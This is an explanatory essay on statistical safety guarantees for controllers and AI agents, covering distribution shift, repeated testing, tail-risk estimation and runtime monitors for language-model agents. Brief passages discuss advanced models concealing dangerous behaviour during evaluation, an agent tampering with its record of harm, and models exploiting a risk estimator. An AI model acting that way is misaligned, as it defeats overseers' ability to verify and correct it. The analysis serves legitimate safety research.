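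Suppose that 1% of trips now take place in fog, which never occurred in the tests. With an ε of 1%, the bound rises to 2%. Reducing ε to one in a million takes about 10,000 times as many clean tests but only roughly halves the bound, to 1.0001%.

A shift in the distribution of single steps can raise the failure probability more, because its effect adds up over many steps. The car that halves its offset left its lane on at most about 0.5% of 1,000-step trips when large gusts had a probability of 10⁻⁴ per step. If a stormier season makes another 0.1% of gusts large, that bound rises to about 30%.

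If no event is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the tests, the earlier bound cε still applies, so a small ε is still useful. But if fog occurs in use and never occurred in the tests, c is infinite and the bound no longer limits the probability of failure.

### Allowing for a shift in advance

Distributionally robust methods certify the system for every distribution within a chosen limit on the shift from P. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists three ways to choose that limit. Engineers can set it from prior knowledge, estimate it from additional data, or try several values to see how the guarantee weakens. Trying several values shows how large a shift the system tolerates, but not whether a larger one will occur.

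Many of these methods use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we must move cases to turn one distribution into the other. It suits the gap between a simulator and reality, where every simulated trip may be slightly wrong, because it stays small when the errors are small. The total variation distance can be close to 1 in this situation, because hardly any real trip exactly matches a simulated one.

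Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove a bound for designs chosen from simulated data. Let μ be a limit on the Wasserstein distance, and let ε_R bound the probability that a simulated case lies within distance R of a failing one. Then, with the stated confidence,

P(failure in reality) ≤ ε_R + μ/R

To prove this, we pair each real case with a simulated one so that the average distance within a pair is at most μ. If no pairing achieves μ exactly, some come as close as we like. At most a fraction μ/R of the pairs can be more than R apart, or the average would exceed μ. In the remaining pairs, any simulated case paired with a real failure lies within R of that failure, so it is already included in ε_R.

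A larger R reduces the second term but raises the first. In one example, Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points from a disc of radius 1 and enclosed them in the smallest convex region. A new point outside the region counts as a failure. For a μ of 0.001, the best of 30 values of R bounded the risk at 20.9%. When they moved points from just inside the region to just outside it, using the full shift that μ allows, the true risk was 11.8%. With 2,000 points and a tenth of the shift, the bound was 6.6% and the true risk was 3.7%.

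*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses the same formula to bound the probability that a trajectory leaves an estimated region. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) bounds a controller's average cost under a shift, with a penalty that depends on how vulnerable the controller is. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance may be a better fit for a simulator that gets tyre grip slightly wrong and omits fog, because it allows small changes in every case and arbitrary changes in a fraction of them.

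The gap between simulated and real behavior can be large enough to matter. Akella and Ames verified the Robotarium's simulator and then found counterexamples on the real robots. Engineers can avoid the problem by running 299 trips in the real world. If none fails, they can be 95% confident that the real failure rate is at most 1%, however poor the simulator is. Bounding the shift between simulator and reality, for example by measuring the grip of real roads, therefore saves effort only if it is easier than running those trips.

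### When the controller changes the data

Changing the controller also shifts the distribution, because a new controller visits different states. Imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy an expert such as a human driver, has this problem from the start. The training data contain the states the expert visits. After one mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never reached, and the data provide no bound on how badly it performs from there.

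*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over T steps, the learner's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because every remaining step may then be bad.

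With an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, a learner that recovers immediately averages 0.1 bad steps. One that never recovers averages 4.9, or 18.8 over 200 steps. A common fix is to let the learner drive, ask the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and train again. This takes more of the expert's time and requires letting an imperfect learner drive.

A safety filter can invalidate its own guarantee in a similar way. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old controller is always safe and the new one always fails. The example can be put in terms of a car whose distance x from the kerb starts between 0 and 1. In the engineers' model, a command u moves the car away from the kerb at speed u. In reality the steering is reversed, and the speed is −(1 + x)u.

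The old controller always gives the command −0.3, which moves the real car away from the kerb. In 90% of runs with this controller, the model's error never exceeds 1.34, so the engineers build a filter that keeps the car safe whenever the error is at most 1.34. But in the model, the old command moves the car towards the kerb, so the filter steers hard the other way and drives every real car into the kerb. With the filter, the model's error exceeds 1.34 in every run.

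Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect new data after each update and limit how far the next one may go. Let r be the filter's current margin for model error, and let q be the margin that the latest data support. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the error can grow per unit of change in the margin. If r is 2, q is 1 and κ is 0.3, the next margin must be at least 1.23 instead of 1. The limit on κ comes from Lipschitz constants and can grow exponentially with the length of a run. The proof that the margins settle down requires κ to be below one third.

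The test used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles, with 200 new runs in each of 20 rounds. The margin was meant to cover the model's error in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration that did not allow for the shift, and 99.8% with the full method. However, the robot avoided every obstacle under all three methods, even when the margin missed the 90% target.

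The guarantee covers one update at a time, with a δ of 5%. Over 20 updates, the δs add up to 100%. Keeping the total at 5% would require a δ of 0.25% per update, and the formula then gives a minimum of 300 runs per round.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), applied the idea to robots among people or vehicles that react to them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three other repairs, which offer weaker guarantees. One reweights old data, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Another converges to a stable distribution but doesn't guarantee coverage after each update. The third controls only the long-run average error.

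### Twenty attempts at the same test

Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails on at most 1% of trips. They start a test of 299 trips, see a failure, adjust the controller and test it on new trips, up to 20 times. If every version has a failure rate just above 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

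so the true δ is 64%.

The union bound, which adds up the δs of the attempts, corrects this. If each of 20 attempts has a δ of 0.25%, the total δ is at most 5%. Each attempt then needs 597 clean trips, about twice as many as before. Campi and colleagues accounted for their 30 values of R in the same way.

Engineers who don't know how many attempts they will need can give attempt number i a δ of 5%/(i(i + 1)). These values never add up to more than 5%. The 20th attempt then needs 900 clean trips.

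If each attempt uses 597 fresh trips, 20 attempts take at most 11,940 trips. They usually take far fewer, because engineers can stop a test at the first failure. A controller that fails on 5% of trips will, on average, first fail on its 20th trip.

In a simulator, designers may want to reuse the same 597 sampled conditions to test each new version of the controller. The union bound still works if they learn only that a version has failed, because the samples then can't influence what they try next. If they also learn how many trips failed, each count may lead to a different design, and the bound must cover every possible sequence of counts. This takes about 18,900 samples, more than 20 tests with fresh samples would need. If they see which trips failed, they can patch the controller for exactly those conditions, and a pass is no longer evidence about other trips.

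### Opponents and optimisers

If a controller fails on one input in a million, ordinary users will rarely see a failure. But an attacker with a copy of the software can try millions of inputs to find one that causes a failure, then use that input every time.

An optimiser can have the same effect without hostile intent. Suppose a route planner searches a million routes in a simulator for the fastest one. Where the simulator overestimates tyre grip, bends look faster than they are, so the planner tends to choose routes with such bends. The simulator may be accurate on 99.9% of routes and still be wrong about the chosen one.

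If the opponent can only change each case slightly, engineers can draw cases at random and count a case as a failure if any allowed change makes it fail. Campi and colleagues did this for a model that predicts intervals from flight data. Training the model to withstand such changes made its intervals 18% wider but reduced the upper bound on the probability of such a failure from 12% to 2.9%.

### The case for worst-case guarantees

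Some researchers argue that a small ε is not enough for AI systems that could cause irreversible harm. Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, argues that such systems can make mistakes but must never fail too badly, even under new conditions or with small probability. His main concern is a system that remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended.

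Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a 99.9% success rate may be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Safety researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, and an advanced model may conceal it during evaluation. If a system can tell a test from real use, the assumption that the samples resemble future runs no longer holds, and passing more tests does not restore it.

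*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safety is impossible to guarantee for highly capable systems. As systems become more powerful, society tolerates less risk, so the permitted ε approaches zero. Yao presents theorems that verification is then intractable and that safe policies make up a vanishing share of all policies. Capable systems also search for unusual cases that serve their objectives, so even rare failures matter.

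Yao concludes more than the theorems prove. The hardness result for a positive ε applies only if ε is smaller than the smallest possible non-zero error rate, so an error below ε means no error at all. For inputs of 100 random bits, that rate is about 10⁻³⁰. Yao treats a requirement of 10⁻⁹ as intractable for any sufficiently complex system, but the smallest non-zero rate falls as inputs get longer, so 10⁻⁹ is far above it. Verifying the 10⁻⁹ limit takes three billion clean tests, which is very expensive, but the number of tests doesn't grow with the system's complexity.

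Yao also claims that the safe policies have measure zero, which means that a random policy has zero probability of being safe. But in the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold of 1%. Developers also don't choose policies at random, so the share of random policies that are safe isn't the probability that a developer's policy is safe.

The argument about optimisation doesn't depend on these theorems and is harder to answer. If a system searches for the cases in which it fails, their probability under the reference distribution is a poor predictor of how often they will occur.

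However, a worst-case proof also depends on a model. The proof that the car stays within a metre of the centre assumes that gusts push it at most half a metre, and a gust that pushes it 60 centimetres can carry it further out than a metre. If gusts exceed the assumed limit on 0.1% of trips, the proof shows only that the car is safe on the other 99.9%. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, and proposes standards that make safety claims easier for outsiders to check.

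Adversarial search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that there are none. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail, as a process that produces inputs at random. The usual bound then applies to its attempts, so if 459 independent attempts all fail, the team's success rate is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. But at a 1% success rate, an equally skilled attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed, and a more skilled one may need far fewer attempts.

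### Failures of different severity

The risk level ε limits how often failures occur but doesn't account for their severity. Suppose two cars each cause damage on 10 of 1,000 trips. The first causes 1 unit of damage each time. The second causes 1 unit on nine of those trips and 1,000 units on the other. Both have a failure rate of 1%. Both also have a Value-at-Risk of 1 unit at the 0.5% level, since 1 unit is the smallest amount of damage that each exceeds on at most 0.5% of trips.

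Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two cars because it is the average damage over the worst x% of cases. For the worst 1% of trips, CVaR is 1 for the first car and 100.9 for the second.

Estimating CVaR from samples requires a limit on the possible damage. Suppose one trip in a million causes damage of a million units. Such trips add 1 unit to the average damage per trip and 100 to the CVaR for the worst 1%, but a sample of 1,000 trips has a 99.9% chance of including none of them. If the damage were larger and proportionally less likely, it would add the same amounts but be even harder to detect.

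Engineers can also set a separate ε for each type of failure, such as 1% for touching a lane marking and one in a million for a collision. The strictest limit then determines how much testing is needed.

### Estimating tail risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center proposes using the structure of the neural network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe too rare to appear in any feasible test. Suppose a detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding an input that activates them all.

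One version of the method starts with the distribution of inputs and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it approximates the distribution of the internal values by a simple one, such as a normal distribution with the right averages and correlations. The approximation at the last layer gives the probability of a catastrophe.

The approximation can miss important dependencies between computations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the answers agree. They always do, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips estimates the probability of agreement as 50%. The center notes that accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, but hopes for estimates good enough to detect a system that deliberately causes harm. The estimates still refer to a chosen distribution of inputs, so they may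 miss a system that causes harm only on inputs its testers can't anticipate.

In early experiments, Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) estimated how often small language models produce particular rare words or word fragments. Importance sampling, with a search for inputs that lead to the rare output, did better than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

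Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest outputs, the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the models' internal values, moving in stages towards values that produce the rare output.

Their method was generally more accurate than the existing extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the existing method did better because it tended to overestimate. The existing method may therefore be the safer choice when a failure would be catastrophic, even though it is generally less accurate.

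In 2025, the Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling its main goal, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for simple neural networks with random weights, using a method that calculates a network's average output from its weights without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

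The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, where the patterns it ignores can matter much more. It also gives an estimate without a δ, so it can't replace a PAC bound. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This training could exploit the estimator's errors, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays reliable when a model is optimised against it.

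## How far do the bounds reach for learned policies and language-model agents?

A clean test requires only sample runs, so engineers can use it even if they can't explain how a system makes its decisions. It therefore works for neural networks trained to control a machine and for agents in which a language model chooses each action. It is harder to certify a region where such a system is safe, or to predict during a run that it is about to fail.

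### Policies learned by trial and error

Researchers call a controller trained by reinforcement learning a policy. It is usually a neural network, and engineers often have a simulator but no equations for the environment. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, verify finished policies in this setting. Their simulator attaches a cost to every step, and a trajectory's total cost measures how unsafe it was, with later steps counting slightly less. They call a policy probably approximately safe if, with confidence at least 1 − δ,

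P( total cost of a trajectory ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − ε

The inner probability is over whole trajectories, including their random starting states. Singh and Easwaran simulate N trajectories and count the number k that exceed the cost limit α. They remove those and fit a linear barrier function to the rest. The risk level is

ε = (1/N) [ k + ln(1/δ) + √( ln²(1/δ) + 2k ln(1/δ) ) ]

The experiments used three simulated tasks, with 10,000 trajectories and a δ of 10⁻⁵. Each task compared a briefly trained policy with one trained for longer. The table shows the guaranteed probability that a trajectory stays within the cost limit.

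| Task | Brief training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 33.3% | 99.7% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 30.3% | 82.4% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 14.1% | 98.4% |

With no violations, the formula would give 99.77%, so the sample was large enough for a much better result than 82.4%. The 82.4% figure corresponds to about 1,560 violations in 10,000 trajectories, so the policy exceeded the limit on almost one run in six.

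A trajectory can also enter the forbidden region and still count as "safe". In the first two tasks, each step in that region adds 10 to the trajectory's cost and the limit in the table is 20, so a trajectory can spend two steps there and still pass. In the third task, each step adds 5, so it can spend four.

The barrier function adds little to the guarantee. The formula for ε contains only N, k and δ, so it would give the same figure for any region. In the hill task, the region certified for the longer-trained policy included 9,433 sampled states in the forbidden region. We can therefore treat the result as a test of whole runs from the usual starting states, but not as a guarantee for every state in the certified region. Binomial tail inversion, which needs no barrier function, would give almost the same percentages.

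In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use barrier functions to decide where a policy needs more training. They train the policy for 100,000 episodes, then fit a strict and a lenient barrier function to 1,000 trajectories. States that only the lenient function classifies as safe are doubtful. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into a few numbers and can generate similar images, generates more of these states. They then train the policy for another 100,000 episodes from starting points that lead to them.

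After the second phase, Prashant and Easwaran compute new bounds for the changed policy. With a δ of 0.001, the lower and upper bounds on the failure probability were:

| Task | After the first phase | After targeted training | After more ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| Pole on a cart | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The targeted training clearly helped, but the upper bounds for these policies are still far above the 0.7% that 1,000 runs without a failure would have supported.

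### Predicting that an agent will fail

A language-model agent uses a language model to plan and act, for example by calling software tools or moving a robot. Suppose a household agent turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. The safety rule is that it must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that reacts only when the ten minutes are up is too late to keep the agent from breaking the rule.

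Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, which they revised in 2026, describe a monitor that tries to intervene earlier. It works in four steps:

1. Experts choose predicates, statements that are either true or false at any moment. For the stove rule these are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for the maximum time". Each situation becomes a list of truth values, so three predicates give at most eight abstract states.
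2. The engineers record traces of the agent at work and count how often each abstract state follows another. In one example, 31 of 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%. They also add one imaginary observation of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that none has probability zero merely because it never appeared.
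3. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The verification program PRISM computes the probability that a run from each state never reaches the unsafe state.
4. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With a θ of 0.9 and a computed probability of 0.86, for example, it would intervene.

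Here ε is a margin of error, not a limit on failures. If ε is 0.1 and a monitor's θ is 0.9, the monitor might let the agent continue when the true probability of staying safe is only 0.8.

Wang and Wei tested the monitor in a simulated home. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, so its failure rate says little about current agents. The effect of the monitor is more interesting:

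| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but it also kept most tasks from being completed. Without a monitor, the success and violation rates add up to 100%, so each run seems to have ended in one or the other. With the strictest halting rule, they add up to 13%, so about 87% of runs ended in neither.

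The warning led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at 0.5. But about one run in seven was still unsafe, because the language model may continue despite a warning.

### The same monitor on a driving system

Wang and Wei also applied the monitor to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo doesn't use a language model, so this test shows that the monitor works with other kinds of controller but adds no evidence about language-model agents.

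In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor always gave a warning. Its timing depended on the scenario and the threshold θ. With θ at 0.3, the warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the collision or violation, and in three scenarios it came less than a second before. The shortest warning is useless because the monitor needs about a tenth of a second to compute its answer.

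A higher threshold gave earlier warnings, up to 38.66 seconds before the event, but also more false alarms on runs that stayed safe. The false-alarm rate was 0% with a θ of 0.3, 75% with 0.5 and 100% with 0.7. The perfect detection rate at 0.7 therefore doesn't show that the monitor can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, because a monitor that always gave a warning would have had the same detection and false-alarm rates.

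### Thirty traces and the conditioning number

Wang and Wei calculate that with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, certification would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household agents. For driving it would take 185 to 1,016 traces, and the guarantee would be weaker. Their experiments used 30 traces for each task or scenario. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it. The results above are therefore experimental evidence without a PAC guarantee.

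The lowest figure, 185, is the number of traces Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With 30 traces, the margin is 0.25, so if the computed safety probability is 0.9, the true value could be as low as 0.65.

The other figures depend on the conditioning number B, which limits how much a small error in the transition probabilities can grow when PRISM computes the long-run result:

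error in the probability of staying safe ≤ B × largest error in a transition probability

To see how an error grows, take a car that is in the state "driving normally". At each step it has a collision with probability a, arrives with probability b, and otherwise stays in the same state. The probability that the trip ends in a collision is

a/(a + b)

If a and b are both one in 100,000, the computed probability is 50%. If the engineers overestimate a by one in 100,000, it rises to 67%, an error about 17,000 times as large as the error in a. For an agent that leaves the state at once, with a and b both one half, the same error in a would change the result by only 0.001 percentage points.

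Household tasks resemble the second case. The agent picks something up, opens a cupboard, puts the object inside and closes the door, so it rarely stays in one abstract state for long. The conditioning numbers for these tasks ranged from 1 to 481. In the driving chains, the car stayed in the same abstract state on more than 99.9% of steps, and B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸.

The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of B, so a B of 10⁷ multiplies it by more than 10¹⁴. For driving, Wang and Wei therefore drop the imaginary observations and use the observed frequencies. This removes B from the formula, but the guarantee covers only the safety property the monitor checks. A transition that never appeared in the traces also gets a probability of zero.

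### What the abstraction leaves out

Collecting more traces can't correct a poor choice of predicates. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of future states depend only on the current abstract state, but a language model's next action can depend on the whole conversation.

Suppose a household agent is working through a long list of errands. On its tenth visit to the kitchen, the instruction about the stove has dropped out of the model's context window, so the agent leaves the stove on. The real risk is zero on each of the first nine visits and 100% on the tenth, but the learned chain gives every visit a risk of 10% because its predicates don't count visits. With a million traces, the 10% estimate would be very precise but still wrong for every visit.

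Wang and Wei acknowledge that their PAC guarantee covers estimation error but not an inadequate abstraction. Engineers who anticipate the problem could add a predicate for whether the instruction is still readable, but each new predicate can double the number of abstract states. Twenty predicates allow more than a million combinations, most of which would not appear in 30 traces.

### Which samples are independent?

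Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that standard PAC theory doesn't apply directly to language-model agents. One reason is that the steps of a run are not independent samples, since each step depends on the earlier ones. Another is that the same instruction can lead to different plans, because the model's word choice is partly random.

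The second reason is weak, because random variation is not a problem for PAC bounds if its distribution stays the same. Coin tosses also give different results each time, and the bounds apply to them.

The first reason matters for some guarantees but not for others. If engineers treat each complete run as a single sample, as in the tests of whole trips, the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the agent must start each task without memories of earlier tasks. Such a test doesn't show how a particular run is going, so a monitor needs a model of the steps and has to account for their dependence.

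Changing the language model is more serious because it affects both approaches. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that engineers must re-estimate all the probabilities from new traces after every update or replacement. The old predicates may also be unsuitable if the new model fails in different ways.

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the guarantee among three layers. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00. The first layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The second compares the current surroundings with the conditions for which engineers certified the robot, and blocks entry to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when someone steps into the corridor. They argue that no single check can replace all three, because the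 necessary information becomes available at different times.

If the layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P( all three succeed ) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This is the union bound again, and it doesn't require the layers to fail independently. If three layers each work with probability 99%, all three work with probability at least 97%, and if each works with probability 90%, all three work with probability at least 70%. Errors in the estimates also add up, so if each estimate is one percentage point too high, the bound can be three points too high.

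Several layers may also use the same language model, so a single misunderstanding could make them all fail. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the bound still holds in this case but is too pessimistic. If three layers at 90% always fail together, the robot is safe 90% of the time instead of the bound's 70%. This is true only because the robot needs all three layers. If they were backups for each other, shared failures would raise the risk, as with the car's camera and radar.

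### Other probabilistic guarantees

Other proposed guarantees for AI systems don't start from a failure rate over runs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, bound the probability that a single proposed action causes harm. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, bound the share of requirements that a system violates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how a model will respond to the most dangerous of a very large number of prompts. The table compares what is random in each case.

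| Work | What the samples are | What the resulting figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Easwaran | Whole runs of a policy | Share of runs that exceed a cost limit |
| Wang and Wei | Traces of an agent | Error in the computed probability of staying safe |
| Bengio and colleagues | The observations made so far | Probability that the next action causes harm |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Requirements, and situations for each | Share of requirements violated by more than a margin |
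| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Forecast of the highest probability that any prompt elicits a behaviour |

### A bound for each decision

Bengio and colleagues illustrate their idea with a committee whose members each have a different theory of how the world works. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If even the most pessimistic member considers an action's risk of harm acceptable, then so does the member with the correct theory. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this, because the majority may overrule that member.

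With enough theories, one of them will predict disaster from almost anything, so the method ignores theories that fit the data badly. It ranks theories by posterior probability, which combines a theory's initial plausibility (its prior probability) with how well it has predicted the observations. The method keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

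If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

P( harm under the true theory ) ≤ the highest P( harm ) predicted by any theory on the committee

The proof uses a supermartingale, as do the proofs of the barrier-function bounds. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. The expected value of W never rises as observations arrive, so with probability at least 1 − δ, W always stays below 1/δ times its starting value. The true theory's posterior then always stays above δ times its prior, which is enough to keep it on the committee.

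This guarantee is stronger than a PAC bound over runs in that it doesn't need independent data and applies to the action under consideration, however unusual the situation. But it holds only if one of the theories is correct and had a positive prior probability, and samples can't confirm either assumption.

The caution can also keep an agent from acting. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about their rewards. For a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000, so a theory can rule out an action even if it is thousands of times less likely than its rivals. When α was very small, the agent rarely came to harm but hardly ever acted, and when α was close to 1, it acted freely and often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

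Under any per-step bound, risk accumulates across decisions. In the game, an agent can take up to 25 actions, and if each carries a 10% risk of death, the agent has about a 93% chance of dying over 25 actions. In the experiment, a safeguard that used the true theory prevented almost all deaths when the limit on risk per action was low enough, but with a limit of 10% the agent still died often.

Another difficulty arises if the agent can tamper with the record of harm. The theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes a record of harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't separate them, and both tend to stay on the committee. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, it can veto the first attempt, but after any tampering, the false records favour the second theory.

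Nobody can compute exact posteriors over realistic theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. They list the network's errors as an open problem, since the agent might learn to exploit those errors.

### Sampling the requirements

A system can do well on its training objective on average and still fail in rare, dangerous situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, it can improve its score by predicting more precisely how far left or right a human would drive. This gain can outweigh much worse behaviour in emergencies, which are so rare that they contribute little to the average.

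One proposal replaces the single objective with many requirements. Each consists of a way to score behaviour, a distribution of situations, and a maximum average loss. One requirement might concern stop signs and another sudden hazards, and a better score on one can't make up for failing the other. In Aligned-PAC learning, the requirements are drawn from a distribution, and the goal is to satisfy nearly all of them, including those not used in training.

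To test a finished system, engineers draw requirements at random, draw situations for each, and accept the system only if its average loss is within the limit for every requirement. With losses between 0 and 1, they need

2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements and ln 2/(2γ²) situations for each

to show that at most a share ε of the requirements are violated by more than a margin γ. For an ε of 1%, a δ of 0.05 and a γ of 0.05, this means 600 requirements with 139 situations each, or 83,400 situations in total.

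Engineers have to draw about twice as many requirements as the 299 runs in a clean test, because 139 situations are enough to detect a violated requirement only half the time. The total would be higher if they had to judge each requirement correctly.

If the requirement is "no collisions" and each collision counts as a loss of 1, a car that crashes in up to 5% of the sampled situations is still within a margin γ of 0.05. Reducing γ to 0.001 raises the formula's sample size to 346,574 situations per requirement. For this requirement, though, the reasoning behind the clean test gives a much lower number, 693, because a car that crashes in more than 0.1% of situations has at least an even chance of crashing at least once in that many.

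The ε also depends on who wrote the requirements and how they weighted them. The tolerated 1% could include the most important requirement, or the list could contain a hundred versions of the stop-sign rule and nothing about cyclists. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but that system might miss the same cases as the system under test.

They also prove that a training method can satisfy all its training requirements if some policy satisfies them by a margin and the learning algorithm reliably finds good solutions. It is still an open question how many training requirements a system needs before it satisfies unseen ones. The test can only check whether a trained system does so.

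### Forecasting rare behaviour

Companies test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and users then send it billions. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful output, the failure rate is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean about 300 harmful outputs in 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability p that each test prompt elicits a given behaviour, which gives more information than observing a single answer. For a specific harmful output, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, even if the output is far too rare to show up in samples. They then study how the highest p grows with the number of prompts. Under a common pattern from extreme value theory, −ln of the highest p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts rises tenfold.

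For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts typically has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the highest p will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. It is accurate enough to help decide where to look for problems, but it has no δ, and nothing guarantees that the pattern continues beyond the data. The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the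 later ones.

Other methods apply to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to that prompt are harmful. It alters the model's internal values to make it less safe, samples answers from the altered model and reweights them to match the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The result is an average over possible answers to one prompt, so a developer who wants a figure for all users must still decide which prompts to include.

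That decision can change the answer considerably. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve language models, two of them frontier models, use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions. The paper also discusses a method from OpenAI that simulates deployment with realistic prompts. This helps with choosing a distribution, but the method becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer, for the same reason that fatality rates are hard to measure with road tests.
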